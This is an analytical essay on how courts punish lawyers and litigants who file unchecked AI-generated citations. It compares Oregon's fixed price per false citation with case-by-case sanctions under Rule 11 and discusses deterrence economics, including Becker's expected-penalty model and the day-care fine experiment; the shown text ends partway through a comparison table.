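# Fixed Penalties per Error or Case-by-Case Sanctions: Incentives for Checking AI Output

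## Two ways to punish unchecked AI output

AI programs such as ChatGPT can draft legal briefs, scientific papers and business reports, but some of those drafts cite invented sources or misdescribe real ones. The person who submits the draft is usually responsible for the mistakes. Since 2023, courts have punished people who file AI output without checking it, and at least one large archive of scientific papers now does the same. A court can impose a fixed penalty for each error it finds, or it can choose a penalty based on the whole case, including what went wrong and how the person behaved once the mistake came out. Traffic police and safety regulators were choosing between these methods long before ChatGPT, and their experience offers evidence of how people respond to each.

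Courts publish their decisions, so most of the AI examples are legal ones. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

In 2025, two Utah lawyers filed a petition that cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case that does not exist, and real cases that were unrelated to the subjects they were cited for. An unlicensed law clerk had drafted the petition using ChatGPT, and the lawyer who signed it had not checked the draft. What penalty should the lawyers face for filing it?

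In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), the Utah Court of Appeals set sanctions for this petition alone. The judges gave weight to the lawyers' admission of fault, unlike the lawyers in Castel's case, who had kept insisting that the invented cases were real. They ordered the lawyer who signed the petition to pay the other side's legal fees for answering it and attending the hearing, and to donate $1,000 to the organisation "and Justice for all". Both lawyers had to refund their client. Nobody could have known the total beforehand, and even on the day of the ruling the other side had yet to itemise its fees. The judges' reasoning dealt almost entirely with the invented case, and they mentioned the real but irrelevant ones only in their account of the facts.

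The penalty would have been easier to calculate in Oregon. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) set a penalty of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each made-up quotation or false account of the law. A lawyer could therefore work out before filing that a brief with one invented case and one misdescribed real case would bring a $1,500 penalty.

### The checker and the errors

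The *checker* is the person answerable for AI output who decides how much effort to spend verifying it. In court, this is normally whoever signs the filing. A lawyer's signature on an Oregon brief certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the brief's positions, and Lagesen treated a brief based on invented law as a false certification. People who represent themselves are also checkers, and they account for most of the decisions Hicks describes. Some courts now make the duty to check explicit. One state's amended court rules require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

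A *tariff* is a published or settled penalty for each error or violation found, whatever the circumstances. The penalty need not be a fine. arXiv, the main server on which physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". The examples are references to papers that do not exist and stray remarks from the AI program, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. In an announcement reported by 404 Media, an arXiv section chair reasoned that an author who left such things in had not checked the output, so nothing else in the paper could be trusted. arXiv therefore treats blatant errors as a sign of hidden ones, but a paper that misreports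 a real experiment and has a clean reference list would probably escape suspension, because misreporting is seldom beyond dispute.

A *discretionary sanction* is a penalty whose kind and size a judge, officer or regulator chooses after weighing the case. Utah's order is an example. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, as Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A discretionary sanction may also involve no money. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that includes a British immigration case from November 2025 with one fabricated authority and four misrepresented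 ones. The lawyer was referred to their professional body but not fined.

Charlotin's database labels errors by type, and its labels "fabricated" and "misrepresented" roughly match the distinction that matters most here, between easy-to-detect and subtle errors. An *easy-to-detect error* is one that a quick lookup exposes, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. A *subtle error* is one that only careful reading or expertise exposes, such as a citation to a real case for a point its judges never decided. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* lists three things for users of AI to verify, in order of increasing difficulty. Checking that every cited case exists takes a search of a legal database. Checking that every quotation appears in the case it is attributed to takes opening the case and searching the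 text. Checking that every paraphrase is "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says" takes reading the case and understanding it.

A lawyer can do the easy part of checking AI output and leave the rest. Markus Brinsa's commentary *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The cases were real, but the filing described them inaccurately. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate descriptions. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

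### The expected penalty

A fine matters to a checker only so far as somebody is likely to find the error. The usual way to put this into numbers comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), who in *Crime and Punishment* treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. Let *p* be the probability of conviction and *f* the fine. An offender who gains *Y* from the offence keeps *Y* − *f* with probability *p*, and keeps all of *Y* with probability 1 − *p*. For someone who cares only about the average result, the offence is therefore worth

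*p*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*Y* = *Y* − *pf*.

The product *pf* is the *expected penalty*. Applied to AI output, *p* is the *detection probability*, the chance that a court, regulator, opponent or auditor later finds an error the checker missed. Take Oregon's prices, and suppose for illustration that readers find nine in ten invented cases but only one in ten misdescribed ones:

- Invented case: 0.9 × $500 = $450
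- Misdescribed real case: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

The fixed penalty for a misdescription is twice as large as for the other error, but the expected penalty is less than a quarter as large. To make the expected penalties equal, the court would have to raise the fixed penalty for a misdescription to $4,500, or someone would have to find misdescriptions far more often.

Those two remedies are interchangeable only for people who are neutral about risk. Becker showed that a given percentage rise in the fine deters a risk-averse person more than the same percentage rise in the probability of conviction, and that the reverse holds for a person who likes risk. People with experience as judges commonly believed that the probability matters more, and early estimates for seven serious crimes, from larceny to homicide, mostly supported this view. If the same were true of people responsible for checking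 AI output, better detection would do more than bigger fines. But that evidence concerns crimes such as robbery and car theft, and lawyers, who could lose their licences, may well be more cautious.

Checkers also differ from Becker's offenders in what they know. A burglar knows he is committing a burglary, but a checker who skips a citation does not know whether it is wrong. The expected penalty for skipping it is therefore the expected penalty for an error multiplied by the chance that the citation is wrong.

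### Rules and standards

Courts choosing between the two methods have to consider how to run the system as well as the expected penalty. The most useful analysis of this is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). Under a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, lawmakers settle the content of the law before anyone acts. Under a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge settles it afterwards. A tariff is a rule about the size of the penalty, while a discretionary sanction applies a standard. The distinction concerns timing rather than simplicity, as Kaplow (2012) also stressed in *General Characteristics of Rules*, so a tariff with forty different penalties is still a rule.

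Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to create and standards take more work to use. Whoever writes a rule does the thinking once, in advance. Under a standard, the judge has to do it again in every case, and so does anyone who wants to predict the decision. Suppose a court needs 100 hours to settle a schedule of fines and two hours to apply it to each case, while weighing a case from scratch takes twelve hours. After *n* cases, the court has spent 100 + 2*n* hours with the schedule or 12*n* hours without it. The totals are equal at ten cases, and the schedule saves ten hours on each case after that. A court that expects only three such cases would spend less time judging each one from scratch.

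Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and much the same each time, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied, because a lawmaker who tried to set a penalty for every variation in advance would spend most of the effort on situations that never arise. Where rules fit, they also encourage compliance, since people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out what it requires with little effort or expense. But a rule catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct. With a fixed penalty per invented citation, a fake case in a footnote is punished the same as one on which the whole argument rests.

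Filing invented cases is no longer rare. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year. Hicks's count of more than 2,000 comes from the same database less than eleven months later. The conduct is also uniform, since a cited case either exists or does not. By Kaplow's reasoning, a tariff should work well for conduct like this.

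Misdescribed cases, by contrast, range from a slight overstatement to the opposite of what the judges decided, and honest lawyers disagree about where fair paraphrase ends. Oregon's notice applies a standard here, which is whether the paraphrase is objectively reasonable. So even in a court with a tariff, a judge has to read the cited case and decide whether the paraphrase is reasonable before charging the $1,000. The tariff spares the judge from choosing an amount, but that saves very little work on subtle errors, because most of the work is finding the error and deciding that it is one.

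### Mixed systems, and two questions

Few real systems rely only on fixed penalties or only on case-by-case sanctions. Lagesen called the Oregon fines reasonable at least for what looks like a lawyer's first offence, which leaves room for larger fines for a second. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the same court calculated a minimum of $16,500 for one brief. It then capped the sanction at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained in detail how the errors came about. A month later, in *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the court awarded $8,044.25 in attorney fees to the opposing party. arXiv also makes an exception for papers from collaborations of thousands, where it does not suspend every member and leaves the collaboration to identify and punish the one responsible.

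Judges with discretion can also borrow from a tariff. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal judge in Oregon used the state court's formula to fine a lead lawyer $15,500, and in the same ruling struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The formula gave a starting point for the fine but had no bearing on the dismissal, which probably mattered more to the client. The Utah judges had no formula, but they looked up what other courts had imposed before deciding on their own sanctions. Comparing a tariff with discretion therefore mostly means comparing systems that rely more on one than the other.

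A tariff gives people a reason to check by attaching a known penalty to every error, but it can also replace a harsher sanction. Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* that one New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, on top of sanctions that ended the case. A lawyer who had feared a bill of that size might be relieved to face $500 per citation. By the logic of Becker's model, a risk-averse checker will also work harder to avoid an unpredictable penalty that averages $1,500 than to avoid a certain $1,500, so making the amount predictable may weaken deterrence.

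Penalties can also affect which errors people check for. Checkers have limited time, so the more of it they spend confirming that cases exist, the less they have for reading them. *Neglect* means that a checker spends little time on subtle errors because their expected penalty is low. It can happen under a tariff, under discretion or with no penalties at all. *Diversion* means that a checker spends less time on subtle errors than before because a penalty on other errors has taken up the time. A lawyer who spent one hour in ten on close reading before the tariff, and still does, is neglecting it. If the lawyer used to spend four hours in ten on close reading and now spends two, using the other two to look up citations, the tariff has diverted effort. Diversion is the more serious objection to a tariff because it means the fine has made part of the checking worse. It is also harder to prove,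 because that requires comparing similar checkers with and without the tariff.

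## A price per false citation: the Oregon courts

Oregon's set fines for false citations come from an appeal in which Charles Ringo represented himself against a design studio that had a lawyer. The lawyer's brief cited two cases that do not exist and attributed an invented statement of law to a real case. The Court of Appeals calculated a $2,000 fine for those three errors in a few steps. Its judges have since repeated, changed and sometimes skipped those steps.

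The judges focused first on the lawyer's false certification, made by signing the brief, so Lagesen did not have to decide whether the lawyer had meant to deceive anyone. The judges struck the brief, meaning they would not consider it, and ordered the lawyer to explain why they should not impose a fine and decide the appeal without hearing from the studio. The lawyer apologised but did not clearly explain how the invented law had got into the brief. Lagesen saw little reason to think the lawyer would keep invented law out of future briefs without a penalty.

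The judges then fined the lawyer $2,000, payable to the court system: $500 for each of two false citations and $1,000 for one false statement of law. Half of this fine, the first under the tariff, was for the false statement, a subtle error. The final step, adjusting the total to the circumstances, changed nothing in *Ringo* but mattered a great deal later.

Lagesen gave three reasons for treating the matter as serious. First, the lawyer had broken a professional duty, since the Oregon State Bar had advised in February 2025 that lawyers must review AI output for both invented material and wrong answers. Second, the court had lost time it owed to people whose lawyers cite real cases. Third, invented precedents threaten the rule of law, because judges treat like cases alike by following earlier decisions. Lagesen also refused to call the errors "hallucinations", reasoning that a program that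 makes up law is working as designed.

These reasons explain why the court imposed a fine, but not how it set the price of each error. For that, Lagesen looked at the lump sums other courts had ordered: $10,000 in California, $2,500 in Georgia (the most that court's rules allowed), $1,000 in Illinois and the $1,000 donation in Utah. These could show that $2,000 was a reasonable total, but they gave little guidance on what a single false citation should cost, or why a false quotation should cost twice as much.

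The court gave the studio 28 days to file a new brief. If the studio kept the same lawyer, the lawyer had to certify that no generative AI had produced a draft, that every source existed, and that the lawyer had read every case in the brief. Reading the cases would expose a misdescription, but the court required that assurance only from a lawyer who had already filed invented law.

### Doiban and the errors nobody counted

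In March 2026 Judge Scott Shorr applied the formula to a much worse brief, in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*. The judges found at least 15 invented cases and at least nine quotations that appear nowhere in Oregon case law. In the extracts that The Volokh Conspiracy published, Shorr did the sum:

- 15 citations × $500 = $7,500
- 9 quotations × $1,000 = $9,000
- Minimum fine: $16,500

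It was a minimum because the brief also cited real cases for things they did not decide, in "multiple instances". Each of those should have added $1,000, but Shorr never counted them. The judges had decided to cap the fine at $10,000 and did not want to spend more of the court's time on the count.

Leaving the misdescribed cases uncounted was sensible for the court, since the count could not have changed the fine. But it also meant that those cases added nothing to what the lawyer owed, and another fifty would have added nothing either. The $10,000 fine works out at about $417 for each of the 24 errors that the judges did count. Any capped tariff has this weakness, because once a brief contains enough easy-to-detect errors to reach the cap, the court has no financial reason to look for subtle ones.

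Press accounts differ from the opinion on why the court reduced the fine. The ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* linked the reduction to the lawyer's serious health problems. Shorr mentioned those problems when recounting the lawyer's explanation, but gave three other reasons for the cap: the lawyer had answered the court's questions before *Ringo* came out, had explained in detail how the errors arose, and had reportedly introduced new office procedures.

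The lawyer explained that staff had searched the open web after finding little in the legal databases, and had copied citations from a page that looked like legal analysis. The lawyer added that Google's AI answers would still present many of the invented cases as real. Even an easy check therefore depends on using a reliable source. Under the new procedures, a lawyer or qualified employee would review every citation, staff would cite only cases from established legal publishers, and everyone would have more time to read filings over. These changes should stop most invented cases, but they don't expressly require anyone to read the cases being cited.

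Shorr also had a reason to be harsher. Opposing counsel had emailed the lawyer about the missing cases in April 2025 and raised them again in a footnote to their brief. The lawyer corrected nothing for seven months, until the judges asked about it in person. The formula accounts for neither this delay nor the new office procedures. Shorr weighed both, as a judge would under a discretionary system, and the lawyer paid $6,500 less than the formula required.

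### The formula in federal courts

The first federal judge in Oregon to adopt these prices did so nine days after *Ringo*, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. A woman was suing her brothers for control of the family winery, and her side's briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. At Oregon's prices, the cases came to $7,500 and the quotations to $8,000, which adds up to the $15,500 fine that NWSidebar reported.

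The formula produced a fine of $15,500, about a seventh of the total penalty. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke also ordered the lead lawyer to pay $80,000 of the other side's legal fees, and a second lawyer to pay $14,000. He based those amounts on what the errors had cost the defendants and how the lawyers had behaved. The lead lawyer had tried to cover up the invented cases by removing them and refiling the argument, and Clarke wrote that the amended briefs still misstated the law. Those remaining misstatements added nothing to the fine, since $15,500 is exactly the amount due under the formula for the invented cases and quotations.

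Another case in the same federal court, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, ended very differently. A law firm had filed two invented citations, which would cost $1,000 under the formula. The firm promptly admitted the mistake and took steps to correct it, and NWSidebar reports that this satisfied the court.

Federal judges in Michigan were fining litigants for each false citation before Oregon did. In September 2025, one fined a self-represented person $200 per false citation. Two days before *Ringo*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Lothamer Tax Resolution, Inc. v. Kimmel* (2025), Chief Judge Hala Jarbou fined a self-represented defendant $100 for each of 29 false citations, or $2,900. Jarbou had already warned the defendant once, and promised to double the fine per violation each time the problem recurred, so the same 29 errors would cost $5,800 the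 next time and $11,600 the time after that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* shows that Jarbou treated formatting mistakes and the occasional accidental misquotation as not punishable.

A fixed fine per citation can reach subtle errors if the judge is willing to read the cited cases. In *Jarrus v. Governor*, also in Michigan, Judge F. Kay Behm fined a mother and son a total of $600 for three citations to real cases. The filing's descriptions of those cases were plausible but greatly overstated what the courts had decided. The mother and son argued that they had not made anything up. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions*, Behm answered that a real case name makes the error harder to notice, because a lawyer or judge who recognises the case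 may assume that the filing describes it correctly.

Behm took the figure of $200 per citation from a warning another judge had given the pair, so they knew the penalty in advance. They had also told the court that they could not afford its fees, so a large fine would have been pointless. Behm asked what they spent on AI and learned that the son paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT. Behm reasoned that someone who could spend $240 a year on the program could probably pay a $300 fine.

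### Oregon's other penalties

Since *Ringo*, the Oregon courts have often punished invented law without using the formula. In February 2026, Joyce (2026), in *Powell v. Employment Dept*, fined a self-represented man $500 in his appeal over the loss of his unemployment benefits. His briefs contained several invented cases, multiple invented quotations and many real cases that were irrelevant to his points. Under *Ringo*, just two of the invented cases and two of the quotations would have cost him $3,000. Judge Joyce did not count the errors and based the decision on the man's failure to tell the court about them, although he had learned about the same problem in another lawsuit nearly twelve weeks before the hearing.

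Another self-represented person paid the same amount in May. The brief cited several invented cases and numerous irrelevant ones, and Joyce (2026), in *Boersma v. Davenport*, relied on *Powell* for the $500. If this becomes the usual penalty, people who represent themselves will be charged per flawed filing instead of per error. They would have a reason to file a brief with no invented cases, but once they have missed one, finding the next would save them no money.

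*Williams v. Honl*, in April 2026, is the most interesting of the later cases because every error the court described involved a real case. The lawyer had used AI for research and drafting and had not checked the result against the cases. The brief misrepresented six of the nine cases it cited, with quotations that did not exist or claims that no reader could plausibly find in them. For example, it quoted *Staten v. Steel* as holding that private employment disputes are not matters of public interest. The other side pointed out that *Staten* did not involve a workplace dispute.

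When that answer arrived, the lawyer asked to file a corrected brief but did not explain why it needed correcting. The judges refused, partly because the replacement also had problems. The formula would have produced $6,000 if each of the six cases counted as one false statement. Lagesen instead ordered the lawyer's side to pay $8,044.25, the other side's fees for about 23 hours of work. Lagesen described *Williams* as the first of the court's invented-law cases in which a fee award was an option, although the employer's lawyer in *Powell* had asked for one. The judges added no fine because the fee award was already significant and they did not expect the lawyer to do it again.

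For errors like these, a fee award has an advantage over a fixed penalty per error because it rises with the time the opponent spends answering them. Misdescribed cases take longer to answer than invented ones, and the winning side explained that its lawyers had spent extra time hunting for quotations that did not exist and rereading cases to check the brief's descriptions. The court also doesn't have to count the errors. But a fee award fails when the opponent has no lawyer or never notices the problem. The amount also depends on the length of the brief as well as its faults, and most of the 23 hours here went on writing an ordinary reply.

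Lagesen wrote in the opinion that having AI write a brief and "then simply cite-checking" it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". Lagesen also warned lawyers not to assume that AI products from established legal publishers are safe, citing a federal appeal in which one such product had led a lawyer to file false quotations and misleading arguments from real authorities.

The Oregon Supreme Court issued its first two AI orders on June 4, 2026, and neither used the formula. In *Witkin v. McGreevy* (2026), a man who had represented himself went through every citation in his filing, admitted which were false, and agreed that $500 was a fair penalty. The court accepted that amount, struck the filing, and let him submit a corrected version at his own expense. In *Aldridge v. Tussing* (2026), the court asked two people to account for invented cases in their petition. Less than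 twelve hours later, they filed a sworn response that cited at least four more. The court dismissed the whole proceeding without imposing a fine.

### The case for a tariff

The best argument for the *Ringo* prices is that people can know them in advance. Shorr evidently thought this mattered, since one reason for the *Doiban* cap was that the lawyer had responded before the prices existed. But the prices are not easy to find. The Oregon Court of Appeals' notice on fabricated authority lists struck filings, fines, legal fees and dismissal as possible consequences, but gives no amount per error. A reader would have to look up *Ringo* to learn the amount, and someone without a lawyer who looked up *Powell* instead would find a flat $500.

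The number of bad filings also did not fall after the prices were published. In April 2026, nearly five months after *Ringo*, Lagesen wrote in a message later quoted by the Oregon Supreme Court that there was "a rapidly escalating number of filings" with invented law. This is weak evidence against the tariff, because the number might have risen faster without it, and some filers had probably never heard of it.

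A tariff should also treat people alike, since under the formula two lawyers who make the same errors start from the same figure, whichever judge they draw. The lump sums in the cases Lagesen collected ran from $1,000 to $10,000, and a lawyer reading those cases would struggle to say why the lowest and highest sums differed. In practice, the results have been less equal than the formula suggests. The *Doiban* lawyer paid $10,000 for 24 counted errors, and the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* paid $15,500 for 23. That gap may well be fair, given the attempted cover-up in *Couvrette*, but it came from the judges' view of the lawyers and not from the price per error.

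The third advantage of a tariff is that it takes little work to apply. Kaplow's point about rules applies here, because the judges worked out the amounts once, in *Ringo*, and Clarke could reuse their work within days. A known price also lets people settle. The respondent in *Witkin* agreed to $500, which spared the court an argument about the amount. Yet the court in *Doiban* stopped counting at the point where counting became laborious. A tariff saves the most time on invented cases, which any clerk can look up, and a court under pressure will be tempted to charge only for those.

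### When a fine becomes a price

A lawyer who knows that each invented case carries a $500 fine may start to treat the fine as the price of not checking. The fees in *Williams* averaged about $350 an hour. If looking up a case takes six minutes, it costs $35 at that rate. If readers again find nine in ten invented cases, the expected fine for each one is $450. Under these assumptions, skipping the lookup is cheaper when the lawyer thinks that fewer than about 8 percent of the citations are invented and the fine is the only thing at stake.

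No court wants lawyers to reason this way, because it treats a sanction as a price. In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal scholar Cooter (1984) defined a price as what people pay to do something permitted, if they decide it is worth the money, and a sanction as a punishment for doing something forbidden. Both can require the same payment, so Cooter suggested checking whether the amount rises for repeat offenders, as a sanction's would. The website Living Economics illustrates this test with parking and drink-driving. Parking fines rarely go up for repeat offenders, and many drivers treat them as the cost of a convenient space. Penalties for drunk drivers rise with each conviction, because the law does not want anyone deciding that a particular trip was worth it.

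By this test, the Oregon fine is part price and part sanction. Like a price, it is $500 whether the lawyer was careless or indifferent. But Lagesen approved the amounts only for what looked like a first offence, and Jarbou's threat to double the charge in *Kimmel* is plainly a sanction.

Cooter thought that prices work well when officials can measure the harm but only the individual knows what the activity is worth, and that sanctions work better when a community already agrees on how people should behave. Sanctions seem to suit citation checking better, because lawyers broadly accept that they must do it, and expensive time is no reason to let a lawyer file fake cases. Cooter also expected most people to obey a reasonable standard without calculating, partly because the cost jumps suddenly when they violate it, and replacing the sanction with a price removes that jump.

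There is experimental evidence that a small fine can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres but not at the other four. Parents more than ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks.

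Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. They averaged about 16 during the twelve weeks of the fine and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8 over the same period. So the fine roughly doubled late arrivals, and removing it did not bring them back down.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not choose between them. The first is that parents learned how lateness would be punished. Their contracts did not mention it, so a parent who was often late had to wonder whether the centre might eventually expel the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. The second is that parents stopped feeling that they were imposing on a kind teacher and began to feel that they were buying an extra hour of care, so they saw no reason to buy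 less of it than they wanted. After the centre removed the fine, they still saw the hour as a service, which was now free.

Both explanations could apply to lawyers. Before *Ringo*, an Oregon lawyer with an unchecked brief could imagine almost any penalty, and *Ringo* replaced that uncertainty with a known amount. But the day-care fine was less than the cost of an hour's babysitting, and the researchers expected that a large enough fine would have worked. The parents also knew that the staff would notice every late arrival, whereas a lawyer can hope that nobody notices a false citation. That hope weakens the fine on lawyers as a deterrent. It also makes the fine less like the price of a service, since people do not usually hide what they have paid for.

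### Costs beyond the fine

The main reply to the objection is that in Oregon the fine is seldom the worst possible consequence. The lawyer in *Ringo* also lost the brief and had 28 days to replace it, with no extension unless the studio hired someone else. Suppose rewriting a brief costs the lawyer $8,000 in unpaid work, roughly what the other side billed in *Williams*. The expected cost of an invented case in the earlier calculation then rises from $450 to $7,650. A lawyer comparing costs would skip a $35 lookup only if the chance that the case was invented were below about one in 220. The lawyer has to rewrite the brief only once, however many errors it contains, so the added cost gives a strong reason to avoid the first error but less reason to avoid further ones.

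Oregon lawyers cannot pass the cost on to an insurer either. The state bar's Professional Liability Fund, which covers lawyers in private practice, does not pay fines or legal fees that a court imposes on a lawyer as sanctions. The fund's general counsel, Heather Bowman, explained in its newsletter that paying them would weaken their deterrent effect (the issue opens with Dao's *Beyond the Silver Bullet*, 2026).

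Some consequences are harder to put a figure on. Clarke had the *Couvrette* decision sent to the Oregon State Bar, which can discipline lawyers. Newspapers and websites named the lawyer in *Doiban*. Law & Crime used video shared by a Portland television station to quote the courtroom exchange in which Shorr rejected the lawyer's first explanation. A client who searches for the lawyer's name will probably find this coverage.

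A lawyer can also lose the right to practise. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases and for other ethical violations. Four invented cases would cost $2,000 at Oregon's prices. The lawyer had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so the invented cases alone might not have led to a suspension, but few lawyers would want to take that risk.

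These extra consequences bear directly on the explanation that the day-care parents took the fine as the maximum penalty. The Oregon notice mentions dismissal, so lawyers can see that the penalties can go beyond $500. The extra consequences do less to address the worry about manners, because a lawyer who has come to see checking as optional may not think about them at all. Lagesen's insistence that the conduct is grave, and the refusal to call it hallucination, may be attempts to prevent that attitude.

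People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and usually no professional reputation to protect. Two of them paid the Court of Appeals the same $500 regardless of how many errors they had made. The strongest deterrent for them is probably losing the case, as the two people in *Aldridge* did.

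## Sanctions set case by case for the same errors

Most federal judges in the United States have no fixed penalties for false citations. They rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers every kind of unfounded filing in a civil case and sets no penalty amounts. As in Oregon, whoever signs a brief certifies that the law supports its arguments, and Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry first. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026) quoted an earlier appeals ruling that this inquiry includes, at the very least, reading the cases. A lawyer who confirms that a case exists but cites it without reading it has broken the rule, so the duty covers subtle errors as fully as invented cases.

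Either the opponent or the judge can start sanctions proceedings. An opponent must first send the request to the other side and wait 21 days, a "safe harbor" in which the lawyer can escape Rule 11 sanctions by withdrawing or correcting the brief. A judge can issue an order to show cause, which describes the suspect conduct and requires the lawyer to explain why it did not break the rule. No safe harbor applies in that case. Judges started the proceedings in all 50 federal decisions that Rodriguez (2026) tabulated in *Harboring No Hallucinations*. Rule 11 provides for the opponent's legal fees only when the opponent asked for sanctions, and a fine that the judge imposes unprompted normally goes to the court.

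However the case started, the sanction must not exceed what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position from doing the same. Within that limit, a judge can issue a reprimand, require training, impose a fine, strike the brief or report the lawyer to the licensing authorities. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine ordered only a course on AI and new office procedures. For the worst conduct, judges can also use their inherent power over their own proceedings, which includes the power to end the case.

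From 1983 to 1993, Rule 11 required judges to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation. According to Rodriguez, critics called this harsh and thought it discouraged lawyers from arguing new legal theories, and the Supreme Court made sanctions optional again. The same worry applies to subtle errors today, because a bold reading of a case can look like a misreading.

Courts also disagree about the state of mind they must find. Negligence is enough in Pennsylvania and Delaware, but judges in New York and Connecticut must find bad faith when they act on their own initiative. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a New York judge did not sanction a lawyer who had cited three invented cases, because the lawyer honestly believed that a respected colleague had found them. This standard probably protects lawyers most when their errors are subtle, since a lawyer who misdescribed a real case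 can plausibly claim to have misread it.

### What judges weigh

Five considerations recur: the lawyer's candour, whether they corrected the error, whether they repeated it, the harm it caused, and their role in the filing.

Candour mattered most in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the ChatGPT case that Castel decided in Manhattan. The brief cited nine invented cases, and when Castel asked for copies, the lawyers gave him excerpts of fake decisions. He fined them $5,000 and made them write to every real judge whose name appeared on one. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), the lawyers confessed. Their brief had nine faulty citations, at least two of them to cases that do not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling a dispute in the case, ordered their firms to pay $31,100 in costs but sanctioned none of the lawyers personally, because he thought their apologies were sincere.

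A lawyer who promptly corrects an error can avoid a sanction for it. A California magistrate judge refused to punish a lawyer over an allegedly invented case because the lawyer had quickly replaced the brief, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). In *Ledoux v. Outliers*, decided in Washington State in July 2026, a lawyer's filings contained dozens of false citations, and she did little about them after opposing counsel raised the problem. The judge held this inaction against her, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026).

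Repeated errors usually bring harsher sanctions. A federal judge in Ohio found two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline over repeated violations that he called the most egregious he had seen, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026). In extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), one lawyer asked for a penalty of no more than $950, partly because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, though that total could equally suggest that financial penalties do not deter him.

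Judges measure harm most directly when they award legal fees. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025), a Florida judge made a lawyer pay $85,567.75 for the time his opponents had spent answering false citations across four related cases.

Judges disagree most about how a lawyer's role should affect the sanction. Kearney reviewed two such cases. In the Wyoming case, the lawyer who drafted the motions with AI paid $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case, while two others who had signed without checking paid $1,000 each. In the California case, the drafter also paid $3,000, but the co-counsel who had signed paid $10,000. In the Delaware case, the court discovered the false authorities itself, Law360 reported. In its ruling of November 2026, it fined two lawyers but not the local counsel. Local counsel are lawyers licensed in the district who vouch for colleagues from elsewhere, so judges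 have to decide how much responsibility their signature carries.

### Five decisions compared

| Decision | Errors | Conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, June 2023) | Nine invented cases | Defended the cases after a warning | $5,000 fine; letters to the client and to the judges named |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, July 2025) | Five false citations in two motions | Admitted fault; firm checked its other filings | No fine; public reprimand, removal from the case and bar referral for three lawyers |
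| *Parker v. Costco* (Washington, November 2025) | Misquoted, misdescribed and irrelevant cases; altered quotations from the evidence | Apologised, but misquoted again in the explanation | $3,000 fine, over $3,200 in expenses, reprimand; later bar referral |
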